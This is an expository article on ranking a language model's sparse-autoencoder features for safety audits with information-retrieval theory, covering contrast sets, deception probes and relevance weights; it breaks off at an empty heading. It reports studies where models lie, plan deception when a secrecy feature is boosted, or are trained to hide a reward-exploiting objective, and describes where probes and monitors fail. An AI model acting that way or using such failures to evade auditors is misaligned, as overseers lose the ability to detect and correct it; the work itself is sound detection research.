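# Using information retrieval methods to rank a language model's internal features in safety audits

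## What auditors search for and what information retrieval offers

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Safety auditors want to know whether a model deceives its users, treats some groups unfairly or helps with dangerous work. Much of that checking covers only the model's outputs, but some auditors also examine the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Interpretability researchers have built tools that split those numbers into *features*, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as secrecy or a security hole in code.

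One of these tools can yield more than a hundred thousand features for a single layer of a model, but an auditor may have time to read only a few hundred. Information retrieval, the field behind library catalogues and web search, has studied this kind of problem since the 1960s and has a well-developed theory of how to order a collection too large to read in full. Auditors can use that theory if its assumptions hold for features as well as they do for texts.

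### Activations, features and labels

When a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual entries in this list are hard to interpret. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than an activation has entries by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mix of entries) almost at right angles to the others.

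A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover such directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, write its two halves like this:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation *x* with *n* entries and computes *M* numbers, one per feature, where *M* is much larger than *n*. The function σ then sets most of them to zero, producing the sparse code *f(x)*. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's direction, a column of *W_dec*, by that feature's value in the code, then adds the results and a constant to approximate the original activation. Training favours close approximations and penalises codes with many non-zero entries, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

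SAEs differ in their activation function, σ. In Gemma Scope 2, σ zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each feature. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept the *k* largest values on each token and zeroed the rest. Under that rule, a feature can be zeroed on a token just because other features had larger values there, so "the feature fired" means something slightly different in different SAEs.

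As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions, with no constants and a threshold of 0.5. The model processes "Don't tell the auditors about the second ledger", and its activation on "tell" is (2.0, 0.3). The encoder computes 2.0, 0.3, −2.0 and −0.3. Only the first value passes the threshold, so feature 1 fires with a value of 2.0. The sparse code is (2.0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2.0, 0). The missing 0.3 is reconstruction error, which an auditor can't see by reading only the features.

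Feature 1 does not have a name yet. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate it and ask what the texts have in common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. If feature 1 also fires on "keep this between us" and "off the record", its label might be "secrecy". A label can be wrong because it is a guess from a handful of examples.

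The other basic fact about a feature is its firing rate. Suppose feature 1 fires on six tokens in a set of 100 ten-token prompts, spread over five of the prompts. Its rate is 0.6% of tokens but 5% of prompts. The gap can widen with longer texts because a prompt counts if the feature fires on even one of its tokens, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. McDougall and colleagues measured rates over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. They could eliminate every feature with a rate above 10% by penalizing frequent features during training.

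### More features than anyone can read

An SAE's dictionary is its full set of features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the feature for a given concept. It uses public dictionaries for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 131,072 features per layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. Its SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model have about 80,000 features on each of 64 layers, or about five million in total.

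Developers have built larger SAEs for their own models. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. About 65% of those features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

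At one minute per feature, an auditor would need almost 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to read a dictionary of 131,072 features. Twelve million features would take about a century of working time. Looking only at the features that fire on a relevant prompt shortens the list but may still leave too many to read. For the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, Templeton and colleagues report only that an average of fewer than 300 features fire on a token. At 100 per token, a 200-token prompt would produce 20,000 firings, many of them repeats, and at the upper limit of 300 it would produce 60,000. Auditors therefore need a way to rank the candidates.

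### How Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Templeton and colleagues clearly describe how people searched a large dictionary by hand, though newer models have long since replaced the one they studied.

Their main method was to write a prompt about a concept, run it through the model and look at the features that activated most strongly on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was the intended one, for that bridge. The other four in the top five were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that include "Golden Gate", "Bridge" within the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A single prompt worked less well for less concrete concepts, because the strongest features often tracked syntax, punctuation or particular words.

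The team removed some of this clutter by using sets of prompts. They kept the features that fired on every prompt in a set and dropped any that also fired on "negative" prompts, which lacked the concept. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find features related to the model's representation of itself, they asked it questions about itself and dropped features that also fired on a similar question about the weather.

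This is Boolean search, which keeps only the items that meet every condition. It is quick but brittle, because it discards a feature that fires on nineteen of twenty prompts just as it discards one that fires on none. In one case the team went further and fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable code. The classifier gives each feature a weight instead of a yes or no, which is much closer to what ranking theory supplies.

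Labels sped up all of these methods because a searcher could quickly see what a candidate feature represented. The team also looked at features with directions close to that of a feature they had already found, and sometimes sorted features by their estimated effect on the model's next token.

The searches turned up features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, hatred and slurs, gender bias in professions, sycophantic praise, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. They also turned up features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time and self-improving AI. Forcing such features to high values often changed the model's output to match. For example, setting the secrecy feature to five times its observed maximum led the model to plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

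A label search for "lying" would probably have missed the feature that mattered in the project's case study of deception, because that feature's label does not mention deception. The team told the model to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget. The team then looked at the features active just before the reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

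Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the list. A model can have a feature for lies because its training text is full of them, so having the feature does not mean that the model lies to users. The texts that most strongly activate the "treacherous turns" feature include complaints about companies and prosecutors who break their promises. The project is evidence that safety-related features can be found, but it is little evidence of how thorough its searches were, because it gave no estimate of how many such features they missed.

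By 2026 researchers had begun to give the same work to AI agents. In the test by Tan and colleagues, an agent receives a concept, writes up to 64 probe texts per request, sees which features respond most strongly and submits one feature. The agent still relies on prompts and contrasts.

### Two ways to treat features as a retrieval problem

Retrieval research has a standard way to set up a search experiment. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, traces it to tests that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues ran at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. The experimenter needs a collection of documents, a set of written information needs (from which a searcher makes queries), and relevance judgements that record which documents answer which need. The system being tested returns a ranked list, and it does well if the relevant documents rank above the rest. At TREC, a series of retrieval conferences that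 began in 1992, a document can be a news article, an email, a recording of speech or a video clip. The set-up does not rule out treating a model's features as documents too, although they are more unusual than any of these.

TREC's standard collections contain 800,000 to a million documents, about as many as the largest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have features. Judges cannot read them all, and relevant documents are so rare that a random sample of reasonable size will contain almost none. The same is true of features. If 20 features out of 131,072 are relevant to an audit question, a random sample of 200 will contain 0.03 of them on average.

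Features can enter this set-up in two places. In the first mapping, the features are the documents and the audit question is the query, for instance "which features take part when this model conceals something from a user?" A relevance judgement records whether a feature meets the auditor's criterion, and the ranked list gives the order in which to read the features.

In the second mapping, the prompts are the documents and the features are their terms, as words are in ordinary search. A prompt contains feature 1 if feature 1 fires on it. The judgements are now about whether each prompt shows the behaviour. Formulas from retrieval theory turn these judgements into a weight for each term, and that weight serves as the audit score. For example, suppose a model conceals something in five prompts but not in five similar ones. If feature 1 fires on four of the first five and one of the others,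 it gets a high weight. A feature for full stops that fires on all ten gets a weight close to zero.

| Part of the search | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A feature | A prompt or response |
| Query | The audit question | The target behaviour |
| Term | A word in the feature's label | A feature that fires on the prompt |
| Relevance judgement | Does this feature meet the criterion? | Does this prompt show the behaviour? |
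| Result | An order in which to read features | A weight for each feature |

Sorting features by their weights from the second mapping gives the reading order that the first mapping requires. An ordinary search engine instead adds up the weights of the terms that match a query and ranks texts by the total. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with features in *Latent Terms*. They trained SAEs on models built for text search, treated the 32,768 features of each SAE as a vocabulary, and ranked texts with BM25, a standard formula that combines how often a term occurs in a text with how rare it is elsewhere. The new ranking beat the model's own on both of the models that normally compress a text into one vector. This is good evidence that features behave enough like words for a sum over many of them to rank texts. It is weaker evidence that the weights would be useful in an audit, because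 an auditor reads features one at a time, so errors in individual weights can't cancel out as they can in a sum.

Jiang and colleagues' work is closer to an audit because they rank the features themselves, by the difference in how often each one fires in two sets of texts. In tests with a known difference, they had GPT-5 rate how well the top five features matched it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone of voice. But they aimed to describe the texts. One model reads documents that another model may have written, so a high-ranking feature describes the writing and need not play any part in the model that produced it.

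### The audit setting

An auditor starts with a fixed limit on how many features someone will open, read and perhaps test. If the limit is 200, features ranked below that go unread, so the score has to place relevant features in the top 200. Their order within the top 200 matters much less, since the auditor will read them all.

A false alarm usually wastes a few minutes, but a miss can let a deceptive model pass. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto note in *Retrieval Evaluation* that most searches do not require high recall (the share of all relevant items that a search finds), because most users want only a few good answers. An auditor who wants to show that a model represents some concept can also stop at one good answer, but an auditor who wants to rule something out needs high recall. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wasted inspection, a feature is worth opening whenever its chance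 of being relevant is above about 1%, which is a reason to use the whole inspection budget even when the list looks poor.

Even an auditor who could inspect every feature might not find the relevant one, because the dictionary may lack it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They prompted the model with each borough's name, took the five strongest features on the last token, had a model label them and asked a person to judge the labels. Because they checked only five features per name, some of the missing boroughs may have had a feature ranked sixth or lower. The result therefore doesn't show whether a feature was absent or the search missed it, and the same is true of an audit that finds nothing.

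The rarer a concept is, the more likely the dictionary is to lack a feature for it. For four kinds of concept, including cities and chemical elements, the team found that common ones usually had their own feature and rare ones did not. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active features to get its own. Many behaviours that worry auditors are specific and probably rare in web text. The model may still represent them through combinations of broader features, so that no single feature in the ranking is the right answer.

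The choice of dictionary therefore limits what an audit can find before any ranking starts. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 features to most people looking for behavioural traits, though it says smaller ones may also be useful. Gemma Scope 2's training method nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the smaller dictionaries tend to capture coarse, widely reused features and the larger ones more specific concepts. A larger dictionary can also split one concept across several features. A single "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE became eleven in its largest, so an auditor who stopped at the first would have missed the other ten.

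Labels can also be missing. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire that has 65,536 features, but they found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that the difference may come from Goodfire removing a large share of the harmful features, which a safety auditor would most want to find.

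## Defining relevance and building the contrast set

Before ranking features by their relevance to deception, an auditor has to decide what counts as relevant. A feature might fire on text about deception, such as a spy novel, or fire when the model itself deceives someone. Its firing might predict deception on prompts the auditor has not yet tried, or raising and lowering its activation might make the model deceive more and less often. Few features do all of these, so a ranking that is good by one criterion can be poor by another.

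A contrast set puts the criterion into practice by pairing prompts or responses that show the target behaviour with similar ones that do not. Scoring formulas such as the relevance weight compare how often a feature fires on each side, so any difference between the sides can affect the ranking. For example, if the target behaviour is dishonesty and the dishonest replies are also longer, features that track length will rank high.

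### Four grades of relevance

The four meanings form a rough scale, ordered by how much each tells an auditor about the model's own conduct.

| Grade | Test | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Topical | Fires more on texts about deception than on other texts | Does the model represent the concept? |
| 2. Behavioural | Fires more when the model deceives than when it answers the same question honestly | What is active in the model while it deceives? |
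| 3. Predictive | Separates deceptive from honest replies in situations outside the search | Could this feature help to monitor the model? |
| 4. Causal | Changes how often the model deceives when someone raises or lowers it | Does this feature help to produce the deception? |

A feature can pass a later test but fail an earlier one. An auditor should therefore record each result separately and require the grade relevant to the question. For example, someone choosing features for a monitor needs predictive ones and can ignore whether they are causal.

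A feature's label about deception is evidence for the topical grade only. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a party game where a player with a secret role wins more easily by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, most features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" did not activate during the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The team then tuned more than 100 deception-related features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. None of these changes stopped the lying, although tuning a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. The team ran few trials per model and told the models to play ruthlessly, so this is weak evidence about deception outside games.

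A feature can also fire reliably on a concept but have little effect on the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on how well they matched the tokens that activate them and on how strongly they promoted related tokens in the output, and found that few scored high on both. In a study of personality traits, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, found a feature that fired on 88.4% of sentences about conscientious reactions and 9.6% of their opposites, yet steering it barely changed the model's answers. Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features and agreed that steering worked for 138 of them, or 19%. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

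A causal test can also count irrelevant features as relevant. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists 112 "deception features" in a model that held a secret key. It classed a reply as deceptive if the reply did not reveal the key, and counted a feature if steering it flipped the reply. But keeping a secret is not always deception, and steering an unrelated feature hard enough may also flip the reply. An auditor who uses this test should steer random features equally hard and measure how often they flip the reply.

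### Deception: same facts, honest and dishonest replies

A contrast set for deception should hold the facts constant and vary the honesty. One way to do this is to put identical words under different instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this design in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* to train probes, which are classifiers that work directly on a model's activations, without an SAE. They told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply. They also dropped the last five tokens, so a probe would receive "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because the statement is the same on both sides, a feature for whales can't separate them.

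The drawback is that the model did not choose the words and may not be deceiving anyone. A feature might also respond to the instruction rather than to deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes one feature at layer 16 that is active almost only under truthful instructions, and the reverse pattern at layer 32. To check whether such features track honesty or just the word "deceptive", an auditor could add instructions that mention deception but ask for an honest answer.

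The other way is to compare honest and dishonest replies to the same question. The deception can then be real, but the replies also differ in wording. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, a feature that ranks high in both is a better candidate than one that ranks high in only one.

In a contrast set, the kind of deception matters more than the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, and the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the set of facts explained 2.5%. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one test of lying under pressure, a generic instruction pair scored 0.374 and a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found in *Beyond Liars'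 Bench* that SAE features detect lies about as well as full activations do, so the same pattern probably holds for them.

It can be hard to tell which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a false reply may be a trained reflex or role-play. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret service agent with a breach to hide, it narrated itself snapping to attention, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise.

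*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses two partial safeguards. For prompted lies, it keeps a question only if the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. For models with a trained secret, it adds control questions in the same format. For instance, a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender is also asked about the user's age or hair colour, which it was not trained to conceal.

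### Bias: pairs that differ only in the group named

Offensive text about a group usually names the group. In 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language tended to fire alongside features for race, gender and religion. Contrasting offensive comments with inoffensive ones would therefore pick up features for the groups themselves, which could fire just as readily on harmless text such as a census report.

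A better contrast set for bias keeps the text fixed and changes only the group it names. Smith and colleagues discuss a model from another experiment that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality, and the model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. An auditor could give it the same application twice with different nationalities. The features for those nationalities will differ whether or not the model is biased, so the auditor should compare features on the summary, excluding tokens that name the group. Pairs that lead to the same decision can serve as controls for pairs that lead to different decisions. The set also needs cases where the group legitimately matters, such as a question about visa rules.

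### Harm: dangerous requests and dangerous help

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones finds features for dangerous topics. These features show that the model can represent the danger, but they don't explain why it sometimes complies anyway. To study harmful compliance, an auditor needs examples of the model complying with and refusing both kinds of request. Models refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about how to kill a computer process.

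One possible score is the difference in how often a feature fires when the model complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, minus the same difference for harmless requests. The percentages in this made-up example are the share of conversations on which each feature fires.

| Feature | Harmful, complied | Harmful, refused | Harmless, complied | Harmless, refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
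| Numbered instructions | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0 |
| Dangerous chemicals | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Overriding a safety concern | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 55 |
| Laboratory procedure | 85% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 75 |

The subtraction removes features for format and topic, but the highest-scoring feature represents laboratory procedures. It fires only because the compliant replies contain a laboratory procedure.

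DeLeeuw and colleagues gave models 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, then ranked features by the difference in mean activation between responses that traded and responses that refused. The top features they list are for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. They interpret these as a sign of ethical decision-making, but a simpler possible explanation is that responses that traded contain more trading vocabulary.

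An auditor can avoid the vocabulary problem by using activations from the last tokens of the request. The requests must then differ, because identical requests produce identical activations whatever reply follows.

### Matching, tokens and pooling

The two sides of any contrast set should match in topic, length and format. Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening clause, such as one about a boss waiting for a project, followed by opposite reactions. They then had a model paraphrase all 500 pairs for each trait and repeated the search. The features they had selected passed again, though the one for openness passed narrowly. It fired on 208 sentences of one kind and 113 of the other, a gap of 95 when the minimum was 80.

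Reply length matters most when the auditor counts how many replies a feature fires in, instead of how many tokens it fires on. A feature that fires at random on 0.6% of tokens will fire at least once in 26% of 50-token replies and 70% of 200-token replies. If the honest replies are 50 tokens long and the dishonest ones are 200, this irrelevant feature will look strongly associated with dishonesty.

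False alarms can still occur when the honest and deceptive examples have similar topics and formats. Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe flagged innocent fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The honest side therefore needs hard negatives, which are examples that resemble deception but are not deceptive. These include fiction, jokes, honest mistakes, honest essays about lying, and open refusals to share confidential information.

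The auditor must also turn a feature's values on many tokens into one number per reply, a step called pooling. If the reply has *T* tokens and the feature's value on token *t* is *a_t*, the usual choices are:

$$\text{max} = \max_t a_t \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \qquad \text{sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

Suppose in a 100-token reply, feature A fires once with a value of 8 and feature B fires on every token with a value of 0.5. Feature A has the higher maximum, but feature B has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.08) and sum (50 against 8). The maximum suits a lie told in one clause, while the mean suits an evasive tone that runs through the whole reply. The sum grows with length, so it needs replies of closely matched length. Jiang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Look Before You Steer* (2026) all use the maximum and then compare how often each feature fires on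 the two sides of the contrast set.

The SAE should encode each token before the results are averaged. If the encoder computes 8 for feature A on one token and −0.5 on each of the other 99, encoding first sets the negative values to zero and gives a mean of 0.08. If the activations are averaged first, the encoder computes about −0.4, which the SAE sets to zero, so the feature's firing is lost.

### Holding out whole situations

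An auditor should hold out part of the contrast set before looking at any scores, and a random split is not enough. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. These probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained on simple facts with the generic instruction pair averaged only 0.689 on the same datasets.

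In a comparison by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe on a Mistral model scored 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity but 0.13 on false denials of dangerous knowledge. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the honest replies as more deceptive. The held-out set should therefore contain whole situations or types of lie that the search did not use. Both members of a pair, and any paraphrases of them, should stay on the same side of the split.

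Some of the held-out lies should be ones that training instilled instead of ones that a prompt requested. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe similar to the one used by Natarajan and colleagues on both kinds. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 for prompted lies to 0.52 for trained ones. Training may not explain the whole drop, because the probe also did poorly when prompts produced one of the same behaviours.

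### Concealment and confession in a deceptive model

An independent researcher has tried a contrast of this kind on SAE features in a model deliberately trained to deceive. The model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits flaws in the system that rewards it and hides this. Its developers, at Anthropic and elsewhere, published it with 3,573 prompts that each have two replies, one concealing the model's objective and one confessing it.

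The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over its tokens and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features. Forty-three features differed significantly between concealment and confession after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features, giving about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Among them, feature 53054 often fires on praise for the question followed by a change of subject, and feature 6725 fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The same features showed no difference on a related dataset about exploiting the reward system, so they do not simply mark any behaviour the developers trained.

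The exact count is somewhat uncertain. One of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. The researcher also describes a paired test, but the published code runs an unpaired one.

The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of only the replies. Dilution alone may explain this. If the reply makes up a tenth of a conversation, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference to about a tenth of its size, while variation between prompts adds noise to an unpaired test. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly mattered, but they compared only parts of the reply and its formatting, not the whole conversation.

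The researcher also ran the replies through the original Llama 3.3 70B, which did not have the trained objective and so had nothing to conceal.

| Feature | Difference in the deceptive model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Half of the difference for feature 53054 was already present before the deceptive training. Feature 57634, which did not pass the correction, differed even more in the original model. Both features must respond at least partly to wording. Feature 33404 is the most interesting candidate because its difference appeared only after training.

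Even feature 33404 has not clearly reached the behavioural grade. The code runs each reply without its prompt, so the model was processing a finished text, not concealing anything from a user. The replies also seem to come from the data that trained the model to conceal, so the feature may mark the style that this training rewarded. Models like this one may also not be lying at all. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive, several of them built on Llama 3.3 70B, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A better test would have the model answer new prompts in its own words and record whether feature 33404 fires more when it conceals than when it confesses.

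## Scoring features with probabilistic relevance models

An auditor can use a contrast set to count how many deceptive and how many honest prompts each feature fires on, then use those counts to decide the order in which to review the features. Retrieval researchers worked on the same problem for words in the 1970s. They started from the probability ranking principle and derived a formula that turns counts into weights.

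The formula can be applied to features just as it is to words. But it was designed to rank texts, so an auditor who wants to rank the features themselves needs a modified version.

### The probability ranking principle

Under the probability ranking principle, a search system ranks documents by their probability of relevance, highest first. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook on information retrieval, adds that the system should estimate these probabilities as accurately as its data allow. The user then gets the best results those data can provide.

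The reasoning is short. Suppose an auditor has time to open *k* features, and feature *i* has probability *P_i* of being relevant. The expected number of relevant features among those opened is the sum of their probabilities:

$$E[\text{relevant features opened}] = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{opened}} P_i$$

If the auditor has chosen a feature with a probability of 0.1 and left out one with 0.3, swapping them raises the sum of the chosen probabilities by 0.2. Swaps stop helping only when the auditor has chosen the *k* features with the highest probabilities. This is true for every *k*, so the auditor can use the same list, sorted by probability, however many features the budget allows.

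Weighing missed features against wasted inspections also leads to ranking features by their probability of relevance. An auditor who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a wasted inspection stops when that probability falls to about 1%. A different ratio changes where the auditor stops but not the order.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. One is that the probabilities of relevance are estimated accurately. If every estimate is half the true value, the order is still right, but an auditor who stops reading when the estimates fall to 1% will stop too early. Uneven errors are worse because they can also change the order. For example, a score that overrates rare features will push them above common ones that should be read first.

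An auditor can check for both problems by reading a sample of features from several score bands and recording the share of each band that is relevant. If 30% of the top band and 2% of the next are relevant, the auditor can use those shares as probabilities, whatever the score's units.

The other assumption is that the usefulness of one feature does not depend on which others the auditor opens. Robertson considered this the major problem with the principle. Suppose an auditor thinks a model deceives either by leaving facts out (a 60% chance) or by making them up (40%). There are ten candidate features for each theory, and only those for the true theory are relevant. With time for ten features, an auditor following the principle opens the ten omission features. This yields six relevant features on average, but there is a 40% chance that none are relevant. Opening five of each kind always yields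 five relevant features. If one relevant feature is enough, the mixed selection is better, although its expected total is lower.

The principle also covers only one query at a time, as van Rijsbergen points out. If an auditor has 200 inspections to divide among deception, bias and harm, the principle ranks the features for each but provides no rule for dividing the inspections. Comparing probabilities across the three lists would work only if a probability of 10% meant the same thing in each.

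Relevance can also come in degrees. One feature may almost certainly have a slight effect on deception, while another has a small chance of controlling it. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that ranking by degree and ranking by probability are different principles, that neither is adequate alone, and that no single principle can replace both. The simplest way to avoid this problem in an audit is to set a yes-or-no criterion before ranking, such as whether a feature changes how often the model deceives by at least five percentage points.

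### From firing counts to a weight

*Relevance weighting of search terms* (Robertson and Sparck Jones, 1976) uses probability theory to derive weights for search terms. The derivation is based on what researchers now call the binary independence model. This model records only whether a term occurs in a document, not how often, and assumes that terms occur independently of each other within the relevant documents and within the non-relevant ones.

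For an audit, the documents are prompts, the terms are features and the relevant documents are the deceptive prompts. Let *x* record which features fire on a prompt. Let *p* be the share of deceptive prompts on which a feature fires, and *q* the share of honest ones. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the prompt is deceptive:

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(x\mid\text{honest})}$$

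If the features are independent, the last fraction is a product with one factor per feature. A feature that fires contributes *p*/*q*, and one that doesn't fire contributes (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Suppose feature A fires on 60 of 100 deceptive prompts and 5 of 100 honest ones. When A fires, it adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 to the log odds. When it is silent, it adds ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.87. The difference between the two, 3.35, is how much depends on whether A fires. This difference is the relevance weight:

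$$w=\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

To score a prompt, the system adds up the weights of the features that fire on it. The other terms in the sum are the same for every prompt, so they don't affect the ranking.

In practice the auditor has to estimate *p* and *q* from counts. Let *N* be the number of prompts, *R* the number that are deceptive, *n* the number on which the feature fires and *r* the number of deceptive prompts on which it fires.

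| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | r | n − r | n |
| Silent | R − r | N − n − R + r | N − n |
| Total | R | N − R | N |

The usual formula adds 0.5 to each of the four inner cells:

$$w=\ln\frac{(\text{fires, deceptive}+0.5)\times(\text{silent, honest}+0.5)}{(\text{fires, honest}+0.5)\times(\text{silent, deceptive}+0.5)}$$

For A this gives 3.26, slightly less than before. Spärck Jones, Walker and Robertson (2000) call this formula the relevance weight in *A probabilistic model of information retrieval*. It is also known as RSJ or F4. With no relevance judgements (*r* = *R* = 0), it approximates inverse document frequency, a measure of how rare a term is.

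The 0.5s keep the weight finite. Suppose feature B fires on four deceptive prompts and no honest ones. Without the 0.5s, the formula would divide by zero and rank B above every feature that had fired on an honest prompt. Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994), in *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*, explain that the weights are estimated from little data, so a term that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

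The size of the constant is partly a matter of judgement, and it can change the ranking. With 0.5, A scores 3.26 and B scores 2.24. With 0.1, A scores 3.33 and B scores 3.75, so B moves ahead on evidence from four prompts. Van Rijsbergen traces the 0.5 to a rule attributed to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, but notes that other constants can also be justified and that the choice must be settled by experiment.

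The weight does not depend on what share of the prompts are deceptive, so an auditor can use a half-deceptive contrast set even if the model deceives people in only one conversation in 10,000. But the chance that a prompt is deceptive when a feature fires does depend on that share. In the balanced set, 60 of the 65 prompts on which A fires are deceptive, or 92%. If one prompt in 10,000 is deceptive and A fires at the same rates, its firing raises the chance from 0.01% to only about 0.12%. Someone choosing features for a monitor should do this calculation before relying on a weight.

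The model's least realistic assumption is that features are independent. Features for offensive language, for instance, tend to fire alongside features for race and religion. Adding up their weights counts the shared evidence more than once. If two features that each have a weight of 3.26 always fire together, they add 6.52 to the score, although the second provides no new evidence.

A single feature's weight comes only from its own counts, so this double counting does not distort it. But the top of the list may contain many features that mark the same deceptive prompts. Van Rijsbergen describes a partial remedy for text search, in which each term's weight depends on whether one closely related term is present. To link all 131,072 features of a dictionary this way, an auditor would need to compare about 8.6 billion pairs. It takes less computation to examine A and then recompute the other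 weights on the 135 prompts where A does not fire, 40 of them deceptive and 95 honest. A feature that fires only alongside A will not fire on any of these prompts, while one that marks a different kind of deception will still fire mostly on the deceptive ones.

A larger problem is that the weight measures how strongly a feature's firing suggests that a prompt is deceptive, whereas the probability ranking principle calls for ranking features by their probability of being relevant to the audit. If every deceptive prompt contains the word "pretend", a feature for that word will have a very high weight but provide no information about deception. Ranking features by weight assumes that features with higher weights are more often relevant, which depends mostly on how well the two sides of the contrast set are matched.

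### Choosing terms and weighting them

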